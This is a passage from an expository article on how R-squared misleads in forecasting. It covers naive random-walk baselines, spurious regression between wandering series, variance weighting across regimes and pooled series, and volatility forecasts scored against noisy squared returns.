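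The two scores can be far apart even when a series is stationary. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.98, each value is 0.98 times the last one plus an unpredictable shock. The series moves 2% of the way back to its mean of zero each period on average, and its mean and variance never change. The best forecast is 0.98 times the last value, and its error is the shock.

If the shocks have variance 1, the levels have a long-run variance of $1/(1-0.98^2)$, or 25.25, and the changes have a variance of $2/1.98$, or 1.01. The best forecast therefore has an R-squared of 0.9604 in levels and 0.01 in changes. The naive forecast ignores the pull towards the mean, which is the only predictable feature of the changes, so it scores zero in changes but still scores 0.9600 in levels. Accounting for the pull reduces MSE by only 1%, which raises R-squared by 0.01 in changes and by 0.0004 in levels.

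(These are long-run values. Half of any distance from the mean remains after 34 periods, so in a window much shorter than that the series behaves like a random walk and the score in levels depends on the window's length.)

### Hamilton's two examples

*On R-squared and economic prediction*, a post by the economist James Hamilton on the blog Econbrowser, applies the same comparison to real data. Hamilton regressed the monthly value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, on its value a month earlier, using data from April 1953 to December 2013. The adjusted R² was 0.997. When he regressed the change in the index on the same predictor, R² was close to zero.

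The two regressions are the same model. Subtracting last month's value from both sides of the first equation gives the second, with the slope reduced by one, so the predictions and residuals are unchanged. But the denominators in their R-squared formulas are very different. In December 2013 the index stood at 1808, which was 1,349 points above its average since 1953. The square of that gap is about 1.8 million (the post's figure of 182,000 has a misplaced decimal point), while the average squared residual was about 625.

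The second example, the interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds, has no lasting trend and was not far from its 1950s level when the data ended. Hamilton regressed the rate on its values in the previous three months and got an R² of 0.992. When the outcome was the change in the rate, the same model's R² was 0.136. The conversion formula implies that the variance of the levels was roughly a hundred times the variance of the monthly changes. The score of 0.136 is more informative about the model because it shows that recent rates had some relation to the next change, at least in the data Hamilton used to fit the regression. A model with no information about the changes would still have scored about 0.99 in levels.

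Some readers of the post objected to its criticism of R². Evan Soltas commented that the scores differ because the equations describe different things, which he did not consider a fault of R². Another reader pointed out that share prices are very predictable, since tomorrow's price will be close to today's, and that only the changes are unpredictable. Hamilton had already told other readers in the comments that the two regressions predict the same prices to the fifth decimal place, and that R² cannot show whether the model is good.

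The objection is correct about the arithmetic. A score of 0.997 accurately describes how much better it is to know last month's price than to know only the sixty-year average. But people who forecast share prices always know last month's price, so that comparison is of little use to them. It would be more useful to a hydrologist who simulates the flow of a river that has no gauge from rainfall. That model has no last value to repeat, so a high R² in levels would be an achievement. The choice between levels and changes should therefore depend on whether the forecaster had the latest value.

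### Twenty-nine models against yesterday's price

Scores this close to one hardly separate good models from bad ones. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tried to predict the S&P 500's closing level one day ahead. They used data from January 2006 to July 2025 and tested the models on the last fifth, 966 trading days. The models had nine inputs, including the latest close, a measure of expected market volatility, the unemployment rate and several indicators of recent price movements.

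They tested five kinds of linear regression and 24 neural networks. The networks were either recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process the days in order, or long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a variant that can keep information for longer. They trained each network 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table shows results for the naive forecast and four of the models.

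| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Correlation with actual values |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: repeat the last close | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, one layer of 30 units | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Lasso (a linear regression) | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| RNN, one layer of 150 units | 58.79 | 0.9967 |

None of the 29 models had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. The worst was 11% less accurate, but its correlation was only 0.0006 lower. Sitaula and Opitz write that on such data the correlation is often above 0.99 for any model that predicts close to the previous level, which makes it a poor way to tell models apart.

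They report the correlation rather than R², but R² would have been no more useful. The naive forecasts are the actual values shifted by a day, so they have almost the same mean and spread as the data. By the decomposition of R² into correlation, scale and bias, their R² must be about $2\times0.9973-1$, or 0.995. The random-walk formula gives 0.994 for 966 values, so almost all of the score comes from the length of the test window and the tendency of share prices to behave like a random walk.

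The evidence that the models are worse than the naive forecast is weaker than the table suggests. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten copies of the best LSTM and of the best RNN, which lowered the RMSE to 53.90 and 53.71. They then applied the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors is larger than chance would produce. The p-values were 0.18 and 0.25, so the naive forecast's small lead could be luck. The study also covers only one index and one split of the data. Still, the models were given much more information than yesterday's price, and it did not detectably improve their forecasts over the naive one.

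Reporting only the best of the 180 training runs would have made the single-layer RNNs look slightly better than the naive forecast, with an RMSE of 52.99. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that reporting only the best run and smoothing the test prices before scoring can reduce an RMSE of about 55 to about 34. Readers would have no way to notice this if the table didn't include a naive forecast.

### A benchmark that scores changes

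One remedy is to calculate R² on changes. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in ProForma-20Q, a benchmark for forecasting company accounts. A model sees twelve quarters of a firm's statements and predicts, for each of the next 20 quarters, how much 78 items, such as revenue and debt, will have changed since the last known quarter. Johnson, Jiang and colleagues chose R² on changes partly because they did not want to "celebrate propagating persistent levels". They note that MAE and MSE are the same in levels and changes, so only R² is affected.

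They warn readers not to expect the usual scores of 90% or more. When R² is computed on changes, they consider 20–40% strong for forecasts several years ahead. On test data from 2010 to 2024, pooled over firms, items and horizons, their own model, Forma, scores 28.9%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scores 27.2%, and the seasonal naive forecast scores −4.1%.

Scoring changes is complicated at long horizons because R² can rise with the horizon even as the forecast becomes less accurate. For the autoregression with coefficient 0.98, the best forecast $h$ periods ahead has an R² of $0.98^{2h}$ in levels and $(1-0.98^h)/2$ in changes since the forecast date.

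| Periods ahead | R² in levels | R² in changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

As the forecast horizon lengthens, the current value becomes less relevant and the score in levels falls, while the score in changes rises towards 0.5. A hundred periods ahead, the forecaster knows almost nothing except that the series will probably be nearer its mean. But the change over that period depends partly on how far the series is from its mean today, which the forecaster knows. If a firm's profit margin is unusually high today, predicting an ordinary margin in five years will get a good share of the change right.

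Johnson and colleagues include a baseline that allows for this, a simple regression for each item and horizon that estimates how far the item typically returns to normal, with the same rate for all firms. It scores 18.3%, more than half of Forma's total. The remaining ten points or so better measure what Forma learned from the rest of a firm's accounts. Scores in the benchmark do not rise with the horizon as they do in the autoregression. Forma's falls from 39.0% one quarter ahead to 22.5% after 20 quarters, so a single slow rate of return is too simple a description of accounting data. Even so, an R² of 25% in five-year changes could come from very little knowledge of the firm.

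### Spurious regression

Two wandering series can have a high R² even when they are unrelated, a problem the statistician Udny Yule described in 1926. According to *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), Yule shuffled playing cards to get independent series of random numbers. The correlations between these series were close to zero, as they should be, but many were close to one after he converted the series to running totals, which are random walks.

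This happens because a random walk varies mostly through slow swings. In a long walk, half a cosine wave spanning the window accounts for 61% of SST on average. Most walks therefore look roughly like a rise or a fall with some wobbles. Two unrelated walks will have a strong positive correlation if both rise and a strong negative one if one rises and the other falls, so r² is high in both cases.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this misleads a standard analysis. They simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in 76% of cases, instead of the expected 5% or so. The average adjusted R² was 0.26. With five unrelated walks as predictors, it was 0.59, and 96% of the regressions were significant. When they repeated the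 regressions on changes from one period to the next, the average adjusted R² was never more than 0.012.

Stationary series can cause the same trouble if they are persistent enough. Granger and Newbold use an approximate formula to calculate that the expected R² between two independent autoregressions with coefficient 0.9, observed for 20 periods, is 0.47.

More data does not solve this problem. Phillips (1985), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, proved that for independent random walks the t-ratio used in the usual test grows without limit as the sample gets longer. Ventosa-Santaulària's review adds that it grows with the square root of the sample size $n$ and that R² does not shrink towards zero. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains why R² does not shrink. A long random walk is statistically like a stretched short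 one, so the distribution of the correlation between two walks is the same for any window length. If both walks also have drift, $1-R^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so R² approaches one even though the series are unrelated.

Replacing the correlation with a more flexible measure does not solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same defect in distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones.

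There are many published examples. *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, a textbook chapter, regresses attendance at American League baseball games on GDP per head over 47 years and gets an R² of 0.939 in levels and 0.005 in changes. Granger and Newbold cite a 1971 regression of British consumption on the money stock and one other variable, for 1947 to 1962, in which the adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. As a joke, Plosser and Schwert regressed the logarithm of national income on the logarithm of accumulated sunspots and got an R² of 0.82. Ames and Reiter got a high R² by regressing economic series on several randomly chosen others, probably for the same reason, since most economic series wander or trend.

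A low R² in changes doesn't disprove a relationship in levels. Richer people may well go to more baseball games, but with a delay that year-to-year changes don't capture. Two series can also share a random trend, as the prices of gold in London and New York do, so that the gap between them stays within bounds. Econometricians call such series cointegrated, and a regression in levels estimates their relationship unusually well. Granger and Newbold recommend estimating a model in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

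Granger and Newbold also recommend looking at the residuals. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2 when neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when each residual is nearly the same as the last. In their simulations with one predictor, it averaged 0.32 for regressions in levels and 2.00 for regressions in changes. A high R² with a Durbin–Watson value far below 2 means that the part of the series left unexplained still wanders, and they conclude that such an equation is misspecified.

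A test window should usually expose a spurious regression if the series have no drift, because nothing makes the series keep moving together once the analyst has fixed the slope. The test is less reliable when the series have drift. A line that links attendance to GDP, for example, could score well for several more years simply because both keep rising.

### Fit to past data and accuracy on new data

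If unrelated series can fit this well, we should not expect a good fit to guarantee good forecasts. Armstrong collects several studies that compared fit with forecast accuracy. In 1979, Elliott and Baier published models of interest rates that fitted past data with an R² as high as 0.996, but forecast one month ahead less accurately than the naive forecast. Interest rates wander so slowly that a model can fit them with an R² above 0.99 by tracking their level, as Hamilton's Treasury regression did, but a forecaster needs to predict the small part left over.

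Such results can have causes other than persistence. Ferber fitted seven models of total American savings to data from 1923 to 1940 and used them to forecast 1947 to 1949. He found only a small relationship between R² on the earlier data and accuracy on the later data, as might be expected when a world war separated the two periods. Mayer reached a similar conclusion in 1975 from 99 comparisons in economics journals. Sexton compared six models of house values in 77 Minnesota counties and also found little relationship between fit and accuracy. Those models forecast changes in value, so a large SST in levels cannot explain the result. More likely causes are overfitting and relationships that shift over time.

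The largest comparison in Armstrong's review had a less clear result. In 1990, Pant and Starbuck ranked 13 forecasting methods with seasonal adjustment by how well they fitted the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a public contest between forecasting methods, and then by how accurately they forecast new data. With the mean absolute percentage error as the measure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and 0.2 for six periods ahead. Fit therefore helped somewhat in choosing a method to forecast one period ahead, but not much for six periods ahead.

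With RMSE, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.20, so the methods that fitted best tended to forecast slightly worse. This may be partly because a few series with large numbers dominate an RMSE pooled over many series. But when Pant and Starbuck put all the series on a common scale, the correlations were still only 0.16 and −0.18. Armstrong concludes that fit is a weak guide to forecasting accuracy and recommends comparing methods on held-back data. That guards against overfitting but doesn't solve the problem with the denominator of R², since the naive forecast of the S&P 500 had an R² of 0.995 on held-back data.

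## Changing variance: which observations decide the score

In Pant and Starbuck's comparison of forecasting methods, a few series with large values may have dominated the pooled RMSE. A similar problem arises within a single series when its variance changes. Squared errors and squared deviations are both largest in volatile periods, so R² over a long test window can mostly reflect how well the model did in a small part of it.

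### R-squared as a weighted average

Divide the test window into regimes, such as calm and turbulent weeks on a stock market. For regime $g$, let $SSE_g$ be the sum of its squared errors and $SST_g$ the sum of its squared deviations from the mean of the whole window. Added up over the regimes, these give SSE and SST, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_g SSE_g}{SST}=\sum_g \frac{SST_g}{SST}\left(1-\frac{SSE_g}{SST_g}\right)=\sum_g w_g R_g^2$$

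The overall score is an average of the regimes' scores, weighted by each regime's share of SST, $w_g$. This share depends on the number of observations in the regime and their mean squared distance from the common mean.

Suppose a window has 90 calm observations with variance 1 and 10 turbulent ones with variance 100, all around the same mean. The calm observations contribute 90 to SST and the turbulent ones 1,000, so 10% of the observations account for about 92% of SST. A model with an R² of 0.8 in calm periods and 0 in turbulent ones gets an overall R² of 0.07. Swapping the two scores raises the overall R² to 0.73.

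Ranking the two models by R-squared is fair if the harm from an error grows with its square. The model that does well in turbulence has an RMSE of 1.7, against 3.2 for the model that scores 0.07, and it avoids the most harmful errors. But the lower-scoring model gives the better forecast on nine days out of ten, so a user who needs a good figure on most days would prefer it.

Uneven weights also make the score less reliable. A weighted average over these 100 observations is about as variable as an evenly weighted average over 12. If one or two of the ten turbulent outcomes had been different, the ranking of two similar models could easily have changed.

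### When only the noise grows, and when everything grows

R² can fall in a volatile period even if the model is as good as before. Suppose the bakery's expected daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 2 loaves, because of the weather and the day of the week, and the baker calculates them exactly. Actual sales differ unpredictably from expected sales, with a standard deviation of 1 loaf. The predictable part has variance 4 and the total has variance 5, so R² is 0.8.

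Now roadworks outside the shop make sales more erratic, raising the standard deviation of the unpredictable part to 4 loaves. The total variance becomes 4 + 16 = 20, and R² drops to 0.2. The baker still forecasts expected sales exactly, and knowing that sales have become harder to predict does not improve the baker's R².

If the bakery instead quadruples in size, and the predictable and unpredictable parts both quadruple, R² stays at 0.8 while the typical error rises from 1 loaf to 4.

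| Month | Variance of sales | MSE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only the noise grows | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Everything grows | 80 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The baker's method fails | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, sales behave as in an ordinary month, but the baker's estimates of expected sales have gone wrong and add 3 to the MSE. R² is 0.2, the same as during the roadworks. So a fall in R² doesn't show whether the model has got worse or the data have got noisier. The variance and the MSE distinguish the two cases here, because the roadworks raise both, while a failing model raises only the MSE.

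A long window usually mixes such periods. If a window has equal numbers of ordinary days, with an R² of 0.8, and roadworks days, with an R² of 0.2, its overall R² is 0.32. This is below the midpoint of 0.5 because the roadworks days have four fifths of the weight.

### A handful of extreme days

The weighting formula also applies when a regime is a single observation. SST equals $n s_y^2$, so an observation $z$ standard deviations from the mean has a weight of $z^2/n$. In a window of 100 observations, a value five standard deviations from the mean has a quarter of the total weight.

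Suppose the bakery sells an average of 24 loaves a day over 99 ordinary days, with a standard deviation of 2, and 124 loaves on the day of the town festival. The festival accounts for 95% of the total squared deviation from the mean. If the baker forecasts 24 for every ordinary day and 124 for the festival, R² is 0.96, even though the forecasts capture none of the variation among ordinary days. If the baker instead predicts every ordinary day perfectly but forecasts 24 for the festival, R² is 0.03.

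In *R²*, a blog post about machine learning in the earth sciences, Martin warns that extreme values can disproportionately influence the score and recommends reporting MAE as well. The warning is fair, but the error on the festival day also has a practical consequence, because the forgetful baker runs 100 loaves short.

River flow behaves similarly, since many rivers run low for most of the year and then flood for a few days. Newman, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA*, measured how unevenly a model's errors are spread across days. They applied a standard model of snow and soil moisture, of the kind US government forecasters use, to 671 river basins with little human disturbance. They tuned it separately for each basin to minimise the RMSE of daily flow over about 5,500 days, then ranked the days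 by squared error.

| Days with the largest errors | Share of total squared error, median basin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

A hundred days is less than 2% of a 5,500-day record. In 15 of the basins, a single day produced at least half of the total squared error. If a model has an R² of 0.70 and ten days account for a third of its squared error, predicting those days exactly would raise the score to 0.80. If one day accounts for half the error instead, predicting that day exactly would raise the score to 0.85.

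Newman and colleagues found that errors were most concentrated on a few days in dry regions, such as the high plains and the desert Southwest, where a river has few high flows and the model tends to miss them by a lot. Errors were spread more evenly in basins with deep snow. The researchers also point out that, because the tuning procedure minimises squared error, 100 days or fewer largely determine the model's settings in nearly every basin, and those settings then apply to all the other days.

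These percentages are shares of SSE, whereas the weights in the formula are shares of SST. The two can differ, since a model may simulate a huge flood well and a moderate one badly. Both mean that a score from fifteen years of daily data can depend on a few storms. A faulty gauge reading during one of those storms could lower the score as much as a real fault in the model.

According to *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024), Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how uncertain R² estimates for river flow are, and suggested examining a distribution of scores instead of a single value. More data makes the score less erratic, but a dry basin may take decades to produce enough floods for a stable estimate.

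Variance can be unevenly spread over timescales as well as over days. Ruzzante (2025) splits river flow into differences between years, a seasonal cycle and an irregular remainder. The seasonal cycle accounts for most of the variance in many tropical, alpine and polar regions, and the irregular part accounts for most of it almost everywhere else. Differences between years are usually a small fraction of the total, though they strongly affect people and ecosystems. Models often simulate one part well and fail on the others, which a single R² hides. If differences between years make up 5% of the variance, a model that treats every year as average but reproduces everything else perfectly scores 0.95, even though it would be useless for drought planning.

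### Pooling series with different levels

Analysts who forecast many series often pool all the errors into one R², which can be high even when the forecasts have no skill on any single series. For example, suppose two shops have daily sales that average 100 and 1,000 units, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the forecast for each shop is its own mean, R² is zero within each shop. With an equal number of days from each shop, the pooled mean is 550, and the variance around it is $10^2+450^2$, or 202,600. The MSE is 100, so the pooled R² is 0.9995.

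The pooled score is so high because the forecasts correctly say that one shop is ten times as large as the other. To see how much this contributes, split SST into the variation inside each group and the variation between the groups' means. Let $v_g$ be the share of SST that comes from deviations of group $g$ from its own mean, let $R^2_{g,\text{own}}$ be the group's score against that mean, and let $v_B$ be the share that comes from the gaps between the means. Then

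$$R^2=v_B+\sum_g v_g R^2_{g,\text{own}}$$

The shares add up to one, so the pooled R² is a weighted average of the groups' own scores and the number 1, which has weight $v_B$. For the two shops, $v_B$ is 0.9995. The earlier formula also holds for them, but only if we score each shop against the common mean of 550, in which case both shops score 0.9995 too.

A pooled score can therefore be higher than the score of every part, but never lower than the lowest of them. Klotz and colleagues point this out in hydrology, with an example in which a model scores 0.77 over one stretch of a river record, 0.75 over a later stretch that contains a large flood, and 0.80 over the two together. By the formula, the difference between the mean flows of the two stretches must account for roughly 13% to 20% of SST.

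One study simulated flows for an American stream, setting one score for the low-flow days and another for the high-flow days. The overall score never fell below the lower of the two. It exceeded both by the most when each part scored 0.5 and only a tenth of the days were high-flow, because the mean flows of the two parts were then far apart. For a neural-network model of a real dry basin, R² was negative in four individual years, and below −0.5 in two of those, yet the score for the whole record was higher than for any single year.

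Klotz and colleagues relate this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. The risk for a forecaster is that a pooled R² mainly reflects whether the forecast can tell the series apart. If a company's shops differ greatly in size, almost any forecast that starts from each shop's own past sales will get a pooled score near one.

### Averaging the scores

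The alternative is to calculate R² for each series or period and take the unweighted average. For the two shops this gives zero, which describes the forecasts better. An unweighted average gives a small shop as much influence as a large one, and a calm month as much as a turbulent one. In the example with 90 calm and 10 turbulent observations, both models average 0.4 over the two regimes, though their pooled scores are 0.07 and 0.73.

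*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* uses both methods. For each of 17 American industries, it sums the squared errors and the squared returns over the months from January 1990 to November 2016, then divides the first sum by the second to compute the score. It then averages the 17 scores. Each month therefore counts in proportion to its squared return within an industry, and all industries count equally. Because the baseline is a forecast of zero in every month, differences between means cannot raise an industry's pooled score, which must lie between its best and worst monthly scores.

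The 2007–2009 financial crisis covers 20 of the 323 months, or 6%. If returns in those months were typically twice as large as in the others, their squares would be four times as large, and the crisis would have 21% of the weight.

Averaging monthly scores would remove that imbalance but would have the problem that Hawinkel and colleagues found when they averaged R² over small parts of a data set. With one return per month, a forecast of 1% for a month with a return of 0.1% would score −80, although it missed by less than one percentage point. The quietest months would then determine the average. It is safer to average over series with long test windows than over short periods of one series.

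### Scoring each regime separately

The simplest remedy is to report a score for each regime as well as the overall score. The return-prediction study does this for three recessions. The fixed-window methods in the table choose among candidate models by comparing their accuracy over a short, medium or long stretch of past data. The adaptive method adjusts the length of that stretch as conditions change, and the regime-switching model is a linear regression whose coefficients depend on an estimated state of the market.

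| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Medium window | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Long window | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Regime-switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

The long window has the best overall score of the three fixed windows. But in the 1990 recession it did worse than a forecast of zero, and only the short window had a positive score. The medium window was slightly ahead in 2001. An investor worried mainly about sudden shocks might reasonably weigh these columns differently from the overall score.

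Separate scores are based on less data, however. The 1990 column covers five months, and because industries tend to rise and fall together, 17 industries provide far fewer than 17 independent tests. The difference between 0.009 and −0.031 could well be due to chance.

It also matters whether the analyst picks the regimes by their outcome or by something known beforehand. If a hydrologist scores only the days on which a river flooded, even the best possible forecast will be too low on average, because some of those floods came from rain that nobody could foresee. Selecting days by something known beforehand, such as the season or the previous week's volatility, avoids this bias.

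The evaluator must also choose the denominator. Scoring each regime against its own mean and variance tests whether the model follows the ups and downs within that regime. Klotz and colleagues also examine a version that divides every period's MSE by the same variance, normally that of the training data. The overall score is then the average of the periods' scores, weighted by their length, so it always lies between the best and the worst of them.

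Turbulent periods keep their influence under a fixed denominator, because their larger errors now appear in the scores instead of the weights. If we divide by the variance of the whole window, the model that scored 0.8 in turbulence and 0 in calm now scores −0.83 in turbulence and 0.91 in calm, and its overall score is still 0.73. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that this version's only practical advantage over plain MSE is its familiar scale.

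### Taking logarithms

If a series varies more as it grows, scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and the actual values can make the observations count more equally. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the values, so forecasting 110 when the outcome is 100 counts the same as forecasting 1,100 when it is 1,000.

In the airline series, the forecaster who repeated the previous month's traffic had squared errors totalling 3,314 in 1950 and 33,901 in 1960, so 1960 contributed about ten times as much to SSE. With traffic in natural logarithms, the totals are 0.179 and 0.138, and 1950 contributes about 30% more. Traffic more than tripled between those years, but its monthly changes stayed about the same size in percentage terms.

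Hydrologists often use this approach. The public data set *Mean squared logarithmic error in daily mean streamflow predictions* gives the errors of three models in this form for 1,021 American watersheds. Wagener (2025) tuned 47 models of river flow to eight scores, including R² with and without transforming the flows.

The transformed score measures proportional error instead. But an airline cares about how many passengers it has underestimated, and a 10% miss costs it much more in August than in November. Logarithms also magnify errors near zero. Forecasting 0.2 cubic metres per second for a stream that carries 0.1 produces the same error on the log scale as forecasting 200 for a flood of 100. For a river that nearly dries up each summer, the driest days can dominate the score, as the floods did before the transformation. If the flow stops, the logarithm is undefined.

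The choice of scale also changes which forecast is best. If sales will be either 50 or 200 with equal probability, a forecast of 125 minimises the expected squared error, but a forecast of 100 minimises the expected squared error of the logarithms. A model tuned to logarithms will therefore tend to underestimate the total when outcomes have a long upper tail. Since the logarithms have a different variance from the original values, you can't compare R² on one scale with R² on the other.

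### Weighting the errors

Analysts can also set the weights directly. With a weight $a_t$ for each observation and $\bar y_a$ for the weighted mean of the actual values, the weighted score is

$$R_a^2=1-\frac{\sum_t a_t(y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum_t a_t(y_t-\bar y_a)^2}$$

A common choice is to set $a_t$ to one divided by the variance at time $t$. Each squared deviation then contributes about 1 to the denominator on average, so a regime's influence depends only on the number of observations in it. This weighting reverses the ranking of the two models introduced at the start.

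| Measure | Good in calm periods | Good in turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R² | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Plain average of the two regimes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| R² weighted by one over the variance | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| RMSE | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Ordinary R² measures how much of the total squared variation the forecasts removed, while the weighted score measures how much they removed in a typical period, relative to what was normal for that period. Both are sensible measures, but a reader who sees only "R² = 0.72" will probably assume it is the ordinary one.

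Analysts often report a weighted score without having chosen it as a measure of accuracy. When the variance of the errors changes, statisticians commonly fit a regression by weighted least squares, which gives noisy observations less influence and so estimates the coefficients more precisely. The software may then report the weighted R². In a 1988 article listed in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *General Statistical Issues*, Willett and Singer warned that this figure can make a regression look better than it is. Weighting changes the outcome whose variance the regression "explains", and the regression can explain a much larger share of the reweighted variance than of the original. The model that is good in calm periods scores 0.72 with weighting and 0.07 without it.

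Willett and Singer proposed keeping the coefficients from the weighted fit but calculating R² from the unweighted errors and outcomes. This restores the usual meaning of the score, but the turbulent observations dominate it again. The weighted R² is still useful for checking whether a model has any skill in ordinary conditions, provided the author labels it as weighted and says where the weights came from.

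The source of the weights matters most on a test window. An analyst who estimates the variances from the test outcomes may give low weight to the days on which the model failed, because a large forecast error looks like high variance afterwards. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the weights before the window begins, using the training data or a variance forecast.

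## Low R-squared from a correct forecast

During the roadworks, the baker calculated expected sales exactly and still scored an R-squared of only 0.2. Nobody with the same information could have expected to do better, because the rest of the variation was unpredictable. In every forecasting problem, the highest R-squared a forecaster can expect depends on how much of the variation is predictable from the available information.

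Let $\mu_t$ be the conditional mean, which is the outcome to expect on average in period $t$ given everything the forecaster knows beforehand. The actual outcome is $\mu_t$ plus noise. For any forecast $f_t$ made from the same information, the noise is uncorrelated with the gap between $f_t$ and $\mu_t$, so the expected squared error has two parts:

$$E[(y_t-f_t)^2]=E[\nu_t]+E[(\mu_t-f_t)^2]$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the variance of the noise in period $t$. Dividing by the total variance and subtracting from 1 gives

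$$R^2=\left(1-\frac{E[\nu_t]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}\right)-\frac{E[(\mu_t-f_t)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The term in brackets is the ceiling, and the last term is what the forecaster loses by missing the conditional mean. As in the bakery example, a score of 0.2 can mean a perfect forecast with a ceiling of 0.2 or a poor one with a ceiling of 0.8. (These are long-run values. In a short test window, luck can lift a score above the ceiling.)

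The best possible R² can be very low even when the forecasts are useful. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% on half of all days and 60% on the other half, and a forecaster always knows which kind of day is coming. These forecasts would help someone choose a day for an outdoor wedding. But if we count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.01, so the best possible R² is 0.04.

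### Scoring volatility forecasts against squared returns

Banks forecast the volatility of shares and currencies to price options and limit their risks. They usually forecast the variance of tomorrow's return, which nobody can observe even afterwards, because each day provides only one return. That return is $r_t=\sigma_t z_t$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the day's variance and $z_t$ is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. On average $r_t^2$ equals $\sigma_t^2$, so researchers have often scored forecasts against squared returns. But if the shocks are normally distributed, half of all squared returns are less than 0.45 times the true variance, and one in twenty is more than 3.8 times the true variance.

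The standard volatility model is GARCH(1,1), short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=w+a\,r_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2$$

A large price move today raises the forecast for tomorrow, and the effect then fades by a factor of $a+b$ each day. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, worked out what R² this model would get if it were exactly right. Let $u_t=r_t^2-\sigma_t^2$ be the unpredictable part of the squared return. Each day, the variance keeps a fraction $a+b$ of its distance from its long-run mean and moves by a further $a\,u_t$, so

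$$\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)=\frac{a^2\operatorname{Var}(u)}{1-(a+b)^2}$$

The variance of the squared returns is $\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)+\operatorname{Var}(u)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$R^2=\frac{a^2}{1-b^2-2ab}$$

With typical values of $a=0.05$ and $b=0.90$, R² is 0.0025/0.10, or 0.025. A forecaster who knew the exact variance every day would appear to explain 2.5% of the variation.

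Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, R² must be below $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the shocks, the average of $z_t^4$. This limit follows from the fact that squared returns have a finite variance only if $\kappa a^2+b^2+2ab<1$. For normal shocks $\kappa$ is 3, so the limit is one third, and it is lower for shocks with fatter tails.

Andersen and Bollerslev fitted the model to five years of daily returns on the German mark and the Japanese yen against the US dollar, then forecast the next 260 weekdays. The formula predicts an R² of 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen, given the fitted coefficients. The actual scores were 0.047 and 0.025. They regressed squared returns on the forecasts, so these scores are values of r², which equals R² in the long run if the model is correct. Earlier studies they cite had found values between 0.001 and 0.106, and some researchers had concluded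 that volatility models were of little practical use.

### The same forecasts with a better measurement

A day's variance is easier to measure from price moves within the day. Realized variance is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals, such as the 288 five-minute intervals in 24 hours. Each squared return is a poor measure of variance on its own, but the errors largely cancel in the sum.

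Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a version of the model in which prices move continuously, so they knew the true variance. For the Deutsche mark, the squared daily return had a mean squared measurement error of 1.138, almost seven times the variance of the quantity it was supposed to measure. When they instead summed the squared five-minute returns over each day, the error was 0.004. They then scored the daily forecasts against this sum, called realized variance, in both the simulation and the real data.

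| Returns used to measure each day's variance | Mark, simulated | Mark, actual | Yen, simulated | Yen, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Eight-hour | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.237 |
| Five-minute | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.392 |
| Perfect measurement | 0.495 | – | 0.495 | – |

The forecasts are the same in every row, yet the actual score for the mark rises tenfold. It also stays close to the simulated score throughout, which is better evidence for the model than a high score alone would be. The yen forecasts do less well, partly because of a few sharp rises in the currency. Without the two most volatile days, the last yen score would be 0.456 instead of 0.392. Even with perfect measurement, the model would score only about 0.5, mainly because it has to estimate current volatility from past daily returns,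 which are a noisy measure of it.

### Ranking forecasts when the target is noisy

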